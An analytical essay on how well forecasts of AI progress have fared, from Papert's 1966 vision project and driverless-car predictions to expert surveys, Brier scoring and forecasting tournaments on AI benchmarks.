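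In July 1966 Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a short plan called *The Summer Vision Project*. He wanted summer workers to build a large part of a system that could see. In July they would write programs to separate balls, bricks and cylinders from their background. In August they would add cups, tools and cigarette packets. In the end the system would name objects by matching them with a list of known ones. Papert chose this task partly because people could work on pieces of it separately.

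The summer ended without such a system, and AlexNet's success with ordinary photographs came 46 years later. Papert's scenes were much simpler than a photograph of a street, although people often retell the episode as the story of a professor who expected a student to solve vision in one summer. He still underestimated the difficulty. People recognise a cup without effort and cannot say how they do it, so the researchers could not judge from their own experience how much work the naming step would take. They also had no earlier rate of progress to extrapolate.

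### Forecasts about driverless cars

The forecasters in the table are economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, US Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx, Lyft co-founder John Zimmer, Tesla chief executive Elon Musk, and Tesla head of AI Ashok Elluswamy.

| Who and when | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Levy and Murnane, 2004 | It is hard to imagine finding the rules for a left turn across traffic | Google's test cars drove in city traffic by 2010, with a person at the wheel |
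| Brin, September 2012 | Ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | Public trial with safety drivers in 2017, public driverless service in 2020 |
| Musk, September 2013 | Cars should be able to drive 90% of miles themselves within three years | Teslas still needed an attentive driver in 2016 |
| Foxx, September 2015 | Driverless cars will be in use all over the world within ten years | In 2025 driverless taxis ran in a limited number of cities, mostly American and Chinese |
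| Musk, December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Not achieved by late 2026 |
| Zimmer, September 2016 | Self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | People still drove nearly all of them in 2021 |
| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such trip by then |
| Musk, 2019 | A million robotaxis in 2020 | None |
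| Musk, January 2025 | Unsupervised driving in Austin by June 2025 | Taxi service opened that month, with an employee in each car |
| Musk, July 2025 | Owners' cars will drive unsupervised in some areas by the end of 2025 | They did not |
| Musk, April 2026 | The same, "probably in the fourth quarter" | Tesla moved the date in October |
| Elluswamy, October 2026 | The same, around the second quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

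Levy and Murnane were the only forecasters in the table who expected too little progress. In *The New Division of Labor* they argued that computers do well at work that people can write down as rules. A driver turning left across oncoming traffic could not list the rules that connect what they see and hear to how they turn the wheel. In March 2004 the best entrant in a driverless race through the Mojave Desert covered about seven miles of a course of more than 140, which seemed to support their argument. But five vehicles finished a similar race the next year, and by October 2010 Google had tested its cars over 140,000 miles of public road.

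Levy and Murnane were right that nobody would write out the rules. Engineers instead used detailed maps, laser sensors and programs that learned from examples. How wrong the forecast was depends on which event counts as disproving it. Google's cars made such turns within six years of the book, but the public could not hail a car that made them with nobody at the wheel until 2020, 16 years after the book. Levy and Murnane gave no date, so even that wait does not clearly refute them.

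In September 2012, at the signing of California's law on driverless cars, Brin told the audience that they could count on one hand the years until ordinary people could experience the technology. Google's fleet had then driven some 300,000 test miles. Waymo began to carry members of the public around Phoenix in April 2017, five months before the five years were up, with an employee behind the wheel. That met the prediction as worded, but most people who heard Brin probably imagined a car with an empty driver's seat, which came eight years after the speech.

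Foxx's claim is even harder to score, because one test car on each continent could satisfy "all over the world". Zimmer's is easy to score, because he predicted that self-driving cars would provide the majority of Lyft's rides, and they provided almost none. He wrote that owning a car cost the average American about $9,000 a year and that the car stood idle most of the time, so a shared self-driving fleet would be far cheaper. That was a reason to expect demand for the service once it worked, but it had no bearing on when the cars would work. Lyft sold its self-driving division in April 2021, five months before the deadline.

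### Tesla's moving date

Musk's early forecasts for self-driving cars kept getting shorter. Slashdot's *Tesla Will Have Self-driving Cars In Just Two Years* recalls that in 2014 he put the technology five or six years away. By June 2015 he expected it within three years, according to Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*. *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015) reports a December interview in which he predicted that within two years a car would be able to drive on any road in any condition. "I think we have all the pieces," he said. They still had to be refined and made to work in a huge number of environments, which is nearly all of the work on Karpathy's account of the march of nines.

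Two months earlier, Musk had suggested to an audience at Stanford that one could judge progress in AI by whether one's own predictions were "going further out or coming closer in" each year (Electrek, 2015). By that standard, progress was extremely fast in 2015 and has been slow ever since. Between December 2015 and October 2026, Tesla's date moved from the end of 2017 to the spring of 2027, slipping by about ten months a year. The standard is a poor one, because the forecast shortened by three or four years in little more than a year and the car it described still does not exist.

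Musk has occasionally specified how much driving data Tesla would need, as well as a date. In July 2016 Tesla expected regulators around the world to require about six billion miles of driving before approving its system, and Inverse notes that its cars were then collecting just over three million miles a day. At that pace they would have needed about 2,000 days, until the start of 2022, though a growing fleet would have got there sooner. In January 2026 Musk said Tesla needed 10 billion miles of data, as Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas* (2026) reports. The two figures may describe different requirements, but if the requirement grows as the cars drive more, the miles already driven are a poor guide to how many remain.

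The January 2025 forecast for Austin, which Fortune (2025) reported, came closest to coming true. Tesla opened a taxi service there on schedule on 22 June, but a Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat and could intervene. After 31 days, about a dozen cars had covered 7,000 miles, according to Fortune (2025), or roughly 19 miles per car per day. That distance is far too short to show much about safety, because a fleet that caused injury crashes ten times as often as human drivers would still have about a three in four chance of causing none in 7,000 miles.

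Musk also overestimated how fast the service would grow. Brooks records that in October 2025 Musk said it would have 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, and that in November he spoke of doubling the fleet, which would bring it to about 60.

Tesla has changed both the promise and the date for customer-owned cars. Mathews (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says Tesla will start adding vehicles it doesn’t directly own* that in July 2025 Musk expected owners to be able to add their cars to Tesla's taxi network in 2026. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) quotes Elluswamy giving the date as "somewhere around Q2 next year" on the October 2026 call. Clubic explains that these cars will drive unsupervised only as part of the taxi network, in the districts it serves. In October the network covered parts of six metropolitan areas, mostly at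 low speed and away from freeways. Owners whose cars have the older HW3 computer paid for the software but will not be able to run the unsupervised version on that computer. Even if Tesla meets its 2027 date, it will deliver something much narrower than the car Musk described in 2015.

Tesla attributes the new date to version 15 of its software, which it described to JPMorgan as a "step-change". Electrek points out that in April Musk had called version 14.3 the "last piece of the puzzle". Elluswamy acknowledged on the October call that the main obstacles were still technological rather than regulatory, and thought this might change in the first half of 2027, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026).

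### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about driverless cars, robotics and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. He had worked in AI and robotics for 42 years. He reasoned that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change each move at their own speed, and that people mistakenly assume they all move as fast as the fastest one. He therefore learned little from a working prototype about when a service would cover a country.

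Most of his forecasts take the form "no earlier than" a given year. The table lists his forecasts about driverless taxis and the city streets they would use, with his own verdicts. The last column uses a looser definition, which counts a taxi as driverless even if a remote employee can help it.

| Prediction | No earlier than | Brooks's verdict | If remote help is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxis with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours, in one major US city | 2021 | Correct, because people still intervened | Wrong by a few months, if Phoenix's suburbs count |
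| Such taxis over a wider area in 10 major cities, using cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | Correct, and unlikely before 2050 | Correct |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Correct, decided early | Almost certainly correct |
| Taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major city | 2032 | "Hemming and hawing" | Wrong by about eight years |
| Taxis on every street of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Open | Open |
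| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027, but by 2031 | First date correct, second in "grave danger" | The same |

In January 2026 Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up well and that he had been slightly too optimistic overall. But a forecast of "no earlier than 2028" fails only if the event comes sooner, so it is equally correct whether the event comes in 2029 or never. Of the 18 rows in his full table on cars, only the one on banning drivers also has a latest date. The good score is therefore evidence that he was not too pessimistic, which many readers in 2018 thought he was, but hardly evidence that he knew when things would happen.

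Brooks's forecast about 50 cities can be checked more closely. Waymo served five major cities at the end of 2025 and planned to serve ten by the end of 2026. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a review from the summer of 2026, Brooks expected Waymo to succeed but saw no way for it to grow from ten cities to 50 in 2027. That growth would take 2.3 doublings. At one doubling a year, the rate planned for 2026, Waymo would reach 50 cities in the spring of 2029, so a fairly simple exponential forecast comes within little more than a year of the sceptic's earliest date.

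Brooks has also been too pessimistic about Tesla. In January 2026 he thought that its planned taxi without a steering wheel was years from "any realistic deployment". Tesla sold the first rides in such a car, the Cybercab, in Austin early that September. According to Clubic, the federal road safety regulator opened an investigation within hours, because American standards require a steering wheel and pedals and Tesla had not asked for an exemption. A small service under investigation may not be a realistic deployment in Brooks's sense, but he did not say what would be, so the argument over his forecast is much like the one over Brin's.

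### What counts as self-driving

The most important dispute about the scorecard is over Brooks's 2032 forecast. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" what he had predicted, eight years ahead of his date. He created a category called "hemming and hawing" instead of marking the forecast wrong. The category is for cases where something looks like the promised achievement but depends on people the public does not see.

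Brooks argues in his defence that the meaning of "self-driving car" has changed. In 2018, he says, it meant a car that drove wherever its passenger asked with no further human control, either from inside the car or remotely. Waymo's cars depend on gig workers and on remote staff, who can tell a car to turn left instead of right. In November 2025, an empty Waymo outside Brooks's house repeatedly tried to squeeze past a delivery lorry with a long load sticking out of the back. He stood in the car's way three times before it turned round, and he infers that a remote employee eventually redirected it.

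The objection is that Brooks reads the term strictly where this protects his score. His 2018 forecast described a driverless taxi with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, "even in a restricted geographical area", and a comment beside it compared the service to Uber. The forecast did not mention remote help. Brooks argues that such help falls short of Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. But since 2021 the standard for that scale has described remote assistance, in which a person gives a driverless car information or advice without driving it, as compatible with Level 4. Brooks can fairly reply that he made his forecast three years before the standard said this.

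He also overestimated how much help the cars need. In January 2026 he wrote that people believed a remote human stepped in every few miles. Waymo's later California filings work out to one remotely assisted stop per 206 miles. The filings count only stops, not advice given to a moving car, so remote help could be more frequent than that.

In his summer review, Brooks agreed to count "Waymo style services" as driverless for the forecast about 50 cities, because the world had "changed out from under" him. This did not change that forecast's result, since Waymo was nowhere near 50 cities. He did not apply the same definition to the 2032 forecast, where it would have turned a doubtful result into a clear miss. If one definition applied to the whole table, his record would be perfect for taxis without human helpers, which companies have promised but not delivered, and mixed for the taxis that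 people actually ride in.

Part of the disagreement disappears when who drives is separated from how many people a ride requires. A gig worker who shuts a car door is not driving, but Waymo has to pay that worker, whereas a taxi driver would have shut the door for free. Brooks's strict reading is therefore weak as a description of the driving but much stronger as a warning about costs. His newer forecast, for the decade to 2036, uses the argument about costs and names Waymo and Amazon's Zoox as the only American companies that matter. In 2018 he doubted that such a service would exist before 2032, but by 2026 he thought Waymo had a chance of making it profitable.

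### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose team had built AlexNet, made the best-known forecast about medical images. At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, he advised people to "stop training radiologists now". He said it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. He reasoned that reading a scan is a matter of recognising patterns, which networks had already learned to do with photographs, and that they get better at it with more examples.

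Both periods have now passed. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in September 2025 that American hospitals had offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year. Vacancies were also at a record high, and radiologists earned about $520,000 a year on average, 48% more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that its radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016, to more than 400.

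Image-reading software spread during the same years. Mousa counted more than 700 radiology products that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared for sale. The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women. Software sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas, and at least one radiologist still read each scan. This method detected 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists and required 44% fewer readings.

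Hinton's forecast therefore looks more accurate about reading certain images than about radiology as a profession. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If so, even a perfect program would free only that share of their time, and cheaper scans could bring in new patients to fill it. She also found that programs often did worse at hospitals that hadn't supplied their training data, and that regulators and insurers were slow to accept readings made without a doctor. Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

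The advice to stop training radiologists was worse than the forecast behind it. An American medical graduate needs about five years to become a radiologist, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2017, almost no new radiologists would have qualified from around 2022, during a shortage. Anyone who acts on a dated forecast has to weigh what happens if it is wrong, and here training too few people would have done much more harm than training too many.

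### The bird in the photograph

In September 2014 the web comic xkcd showed a boss asking a programmer for an app that checks whether a photograph was taken in a national park. She says she needs a few hours. When the boss also wants the app to check whether the photograph shows a bird, she asks for "a research team and five years". According to the caption, it can be hard to explain which computing tasks are easy and which are nearly impossible. The comic's hover text gives the summer vision project of the 1960s as an example.

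Less than four weeks later, the photo-sharing site Flickr put online a working version that used a deep neural network to detect birds. People have cited the comic ever since as a forecast that became outdated within a month.

The comic's estimate of a research team and five years was roughly right for the whole task, but most of that work was finished by the time the comic appeared, two years after AlexNet. Programmers outside the field had not yet heard about this progress. The first ImageNet contest had taken place in 2010, and its categories included dozens of kinds of bird. Flickr's owner, Yahoo, already employed a research team, and in 2013 it had bought two companies that specialised in image recognition.

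### Why the forecasts missed

The forecasts that came too late went wrong for a different reason than those that came too early. Levy and Murnane correctly described the limits of hand-written rules, and the programmer in the comic knew how hard vision had been for programmers, but a method that learned from examples overtook both forecasts. Extrapolating from the older programs would not have helped them, just as extrapolating from the first two ImageNet contests would not have predicted AlexNet's result.

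Most of the early dates came from people who had seen a machine do the task and assumed that only refinement remained. This was true of Musk in 2015 and, in a different way, of Hinton, who had seen neural networks succeed at recognizing photographs and assumed that hospital work needed little more. Papert is an exception, since no machine could do the task in 1966.

Financial interests also favoured optimistic forecasts. Tesla charged customers for self-driving software years before it could work unsupervised, and Brooks thinks many paid because they expected their cars to earn money as taxis. Zimmer was describing a future in which Lyft would no longer share its fares with drivers. A financial interest does not prove that a forecast is bad, and sceptics can have one too. Brooks runs a robotics company, and in the summer review he contrasted its robots, which need no remote operators, with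 Waymo's cars.

Vague wording made the record look both better and worse than it was. Whether Brin's forecast came true depends on what "experience" means, and whether Musk's Austin forecast came true depends on what "unsupervised" means. A forecast can be clearly wrong only if the forecaster states the place, the role of any human helper and the failure rate.

None of these forecasters started from a measured failure rate, a required failure rate and a doubling time. Their errors are therefore not evidence that people underestimate exponential growth, or evidence against forecasts that use those three numbers.

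These cases cannot be used to estimate how often experts are wrong, because people remember and repeat forecasts that failed badly. Waymo opened in Austin and Atlanta in 2025 as it had promised, but successful forecasts like this attract less attention. Brooks reprints a chart of 20 forecasts that executives had made by 2017, and reports that none of the 18 that have fallen due has come true. He uses it to remind readers how strong the hype was, so he had no reason to include successes. The executives were also reacting to the same demonstrations and to one another, so their 18 failures are closer to one shared mistake than to 18 independent ones.

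A complete list of one person's predictions is better than a selection. Hudson Labs (2026) has graded 151 of Musk's public predictions about Tesla made from 2019 to May 2026, recording whether each came true by its deadline. Such a list can show how far to trust Musk, but he is an unusual forecaster. To learn how well people in general predict these dates, someone would have to ask many people for probabilities as well as years before the outcome was known, then score every answer.

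## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known early tests of expert forecasts. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recalls that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the cold war and what would come next. A record of their forecasts could show whom to believe when their credentials did not.

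Collecting every forecast in advance keeps famous failures from dominating the record. The organiser also has to state what will count as a yes, which prevents most arguments like the one over what Brin meant by "experience".

### How forecasts are scored

A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance will happen. But calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

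The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In a survey around the start of 2025, the AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigns to its own models in several areas during the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median answers.

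| Area of risk | Forecast chance of a rise | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Rose | 0.16 |
| Models acting autonomously | 65% | Rose | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 30% | Rose | 0.49 |

The average is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, although two of the three forecasts leaned the right way. The 30% forecast accounts for nearly two thirds of the total, which shows how much one surprise can affect a score based on only three questions.

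A Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise, so scores can only be compared fairly between people who answered the same questions.

### The 2021 contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The first benchmark, MATH, consists of mathematics competition problems, and the second, MMLU, of multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level. The third, Something-Something v2, tests whether a program can recognise what is happening in a video. The fourth is a version of CIFAR-10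 with photographs altered slightly to fool the program.

The last column of the table shows the actual odds of a correct answer divided by the forecast odds, so a figure above 1 means the forecast was too low.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 7.0 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 1.6 |
| Something-Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 1.1 |
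| CIFAR-10 with altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | 0.8 |

Both language results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The vision forecasts were much closer, with slightly more progress than expected on video and slightly less on altered photographs.

Chance played a large part in the MATH result. A model called Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, and its developers published on the day the question closed. If they had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the contest's later MATH forecasts were also much too low. In 2021 the forecasters expected 21% by June 2023 and 52% by June 2025. The record in June 2023 was 69.6%, and by 2025 leading models scored about 97% on a sample of 500 of the problems.

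The prize money came to roughly $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's forms limited how wide a range people could enter, so the forecasters may not have done their best. However, Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to a group that had a strong record and faced no such limits, and it gave only about a one in four chance that the MATH score would pass 50% by 2026.

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reviewed a second round of forecasts, made in the summer of 2022, for the two language benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but GPT-4's score on MMLU was far above their range. Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, did better, as did Steinhardt, who entered his own forecasts this time. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. People who had seen the first year's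 surprise could evidently adjust to it. The vision benchmarks had no second review, so that half of the comparison rests on a single year.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveys AI researchers. Katja Grace has led four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method. The 2016 round had 352 respondents and the 2022 round about 700. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. That round used nearly the same questions as the earlier ones, so readers can see how opinions changed (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

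For each task, the researchers estimated the number of years until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it would be feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year, even if the laboratory chose not to. For occupations, the test was whether unaided machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 the median forecast for truck driving was 2027. That forecast was about what machines could do, and haulage firms may take years to buy driverless trucks, so the number on the road in 2027 will not settle whether the forecast was right.

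Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked 32 of the individual tasks. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine to be feasible by then, and judged that ten were. Progress was faster than forecast in writing text and code, and slower in playing games and in robotics. He put the Brier score at 0.19, which rose to 0.21 after he changed his verdict on two tasks. If the researchers had made every waiting time 1.5 times longer or shorter, they would have had worse scores, of 0.26 or 0.27. Their dates were therefore about right on average.

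The experts also knew something about which tasks would come first, because randomly shuffling their dates among the tasks worsened their score to 0.31. But they only matched the 0.21 that someone would have scored by giving every task a 31% chance, the share that turned out to be feasible. That is a low bar for experts, although nobody could have known the share in 2016. The verdicts on feasibility are also uncertain, since Levermore thought the true number of feasible tasks could be anywhere from seven to 15.

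The wording of the questions has a large effect on the dates. In 2016, some researchers were asked when there would be an even chance of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their median answer was 40 years. Others were asked for the chance of this happening within 40 years, and their median answer was only 30%. Similarly, researchers expected an even chance of an AI-written top-40 song within ten years under the first wording, but gave it a 27.5% chance under the second. Levermore compared ten questions and found that the second wording produced later forecasts in five, the same forecast in three and earlier ones in two.

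The gap between tasks and jobs is larger still. In 2023 the median date for machines that could do every task was 2047, and for every occupation it was 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the researchers' two answers cannot both be right. The dates also change quickly between surveys. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* notes that the date for tasks had been 2060 in the 2022 survey. It moved 13 years closer in 14 months, and the date for occupations moved by almost five decades. A single year quoted from these surveys should come with the question that produced it.

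About 21% of the invited researchers replied in 2016 and 15% in 2023. Those who replied may be unusually excited or worried about AI, or may have more time. A sample of 2,778 doesn't correct for this, so the surveys are uncertain evidence of what AI researchers as a whole believe. The low response rate matters less to Levermore's result, because he scored the respondents' forecasts against what happened.

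### The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament

AI researchers know the field, but few have practised forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, compares them with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In 2022 it brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects that included AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that have been settled.

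The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The last row is a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
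| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question alone, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95, almost the worst possible, and a forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84. The experts were consistently less wrong than the superforecasters. Steinhardt found that one reason was that the superforecasters had missed Minerva's result, which had already raised the record MATH score to 50%. In the tournament's first stage, they gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would be above 55%.

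Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. These results favor starting from a measured rate of progress, where one is available, and adjusting it only for a specific reason.

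### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the institute started a panel to track opinions over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Few of the panel's questions have resolved, but two already have informative results.

In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader's comment on the post points out that the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the forecast of 14% amounts to about two. Before that,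 the four best models had solved one problem each, and three different problems in total. The forecast for 2026 was too low, but a gap of three problems is weak evidence of how far off it was.

The second concerns METR's 80% time horizon. When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's forecast and covered most of the rise that experts and superforecasters had expected by December.

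Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months is a doubling every seven months, so the median expert's forecast for 2026 matches METR's long-run rate. At that rate, an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would grow to eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert did not expect eight hours until 2030. The experts' answers therefore imply a severe slowdown after 2026, with the doubling time lengthening to about three years, although the two medians may come from different experts. The superforecasters' date of 2028 is much closer to the trend, while the public's is 2037.

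The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all desk work at an affordable price. The panel's headline date for AGI is the median expert's answer, 2050, which assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert considered that 80% likely. Without that assumption, the date by which AGI has an even chance of arriving would fall between 2050 and 2065.

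Panellists also estimated what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid progress) as the best match for reality in 2030. The institute reported these estimates as probabilities. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that a panellist would answer "30%" whether they were 51% or 99% sure that 30% of the panel would choose the slow scenario. The objection seems correct, and it means that nobody can calculate a Brier score from those answers.

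### A test of the AI 2027 outlook

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research, progress surges and people risk losing control. The AI Digest survey was designed to track that outlook, and most of its 421 respondents were sympathetic to it. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Respondents came mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, so they do not represent AI researchers in general. The survey tests the scenario's outlook over one year rather than each of its predictions.

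About half of the questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research. RE-Bench covers open-ended machine learning problems, and a score of 1 matches the level of a human expert.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey ran | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
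| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts, given how far every score had to move. On Cybench, some forecasters had expected laboratories not to publish high scores, because a model that is good at breaking into computers attracts scrutiny. Epoch AI found the shortfall on SWE-bench Verified puzzling and doubted that faulty questions explained it. But in February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A program that solved every problem properly might therefore have scored only about 84%, below the forecast of 88%.

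People who expected human-level machines before 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The year's results are therefore weak evidence for or against the *AI 2027* outlook. They could not have settled the question anyway, because some people with long timelines expect benchmark scores to rise just as fast but think the scores are a weaker guide to performance on real work.

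Forecasters did worse on the survey's questions about the wider world. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion. Even with the correct baseline of about $6.4 billion, the bolder forecasters, who assumed threefold growth, would have predicted only $19 billion. Forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

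### Whether benchmarks run ahead of forecasts and deployment behind

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined where the results of 69 settled questions fell within the forecast ranges. Taken together, the results were spread evenly across the percentiles, as they should be if forecasts are unbiased. This tested something close to a common reading of the record, that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores and expect AI to change things outside the laboratory sooner than it does.

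Prieto found a different pattern when he separated the questions by type. Benchmark results tended to be higher than forecast, while computing power and the number of research papers were lower. Economic measures, such as the share prices of technology companies, were slightly lower than forecast, but the difference could be due to chance. Prieto doubts that all of these measures are very informative about AI. One measured the power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers over six months depends on conference deadlines. None of them measures deployment, meaning machines doing a job.

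One Metaculus question relevant to driving was about Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which a program must label every part of the picture as road, pedestrian, vehicle and so on. In early 2021, 35 forecasters predicted that the best score a year later would be 83.7%, and the result was 84.4%, according to Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on semantic segmentation on Cityscapes be* (2021).

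The contests and surveys described here include 15 forecasts of a test score or contest result with a known outcome: four from Steinhardt's first year, four from the 2022 tournament, five from the AI Digest, and one each from the expert panel and Cityscapes. AI did better than forecast in 13 of them, though in three of those the forecast was within 3% of the result. If the questions were independent and the forecasters unbiased, a count this high would occur less than once in 200 times. But MATH and MMLU each appear twice, and most of the results depend on the same improvements in language models, so the count is weaker evidence of bias than that probability implies.

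Only three of the 15 questions concern computer vision. Two of those forecasts were slightly too low and one was slightly too high. Forecasters underestimated language models, but these few questions show no sign that they also underestimated computer vision.

The choice of questions exaggerates the bias. Organisers prefer new benchmarks with low scores, where a single advance can add 40 points, to old ones where scores have little room to rise. It can also become clear before a question's deadline that a forecast was too low, but not that it was too high. The LiveCodeBench score passed the 2026 forecast within weeks, while a forecast that was too high would still be open. Early counts therefore overstate how often forecasts are too low.

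On Metaculus, 78 forecasters predicted that the best top-1 accuracy on ImageNet in December 2026 would be 93.6%. Some of ImageNet's labels are wrong, and a program could reach that score only by reproducing some of those mistakes.

Far fewer settled questions cover deployment. Only the AI Digest's revenue question measures how much people use AI, and forecasters underestimated that revenue. They overestimated public concern, but that is a measure of opinion rather than use. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. This shows that skilled forecasters can badly overestimate how fast a technology will spread, though not that they do so for AI. The many missed dates for driverless cars came from executives and enthusiasts, and none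 of the settled questions counted here measures how many cars or trucks drive themselves.

Most of these questions also looked only one to three years ahead. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. That is a large advantage, but only over a span of months. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-range questions barely correlated with their views about dangers later in the century, so it could not show whose long-range forecasts to trust.

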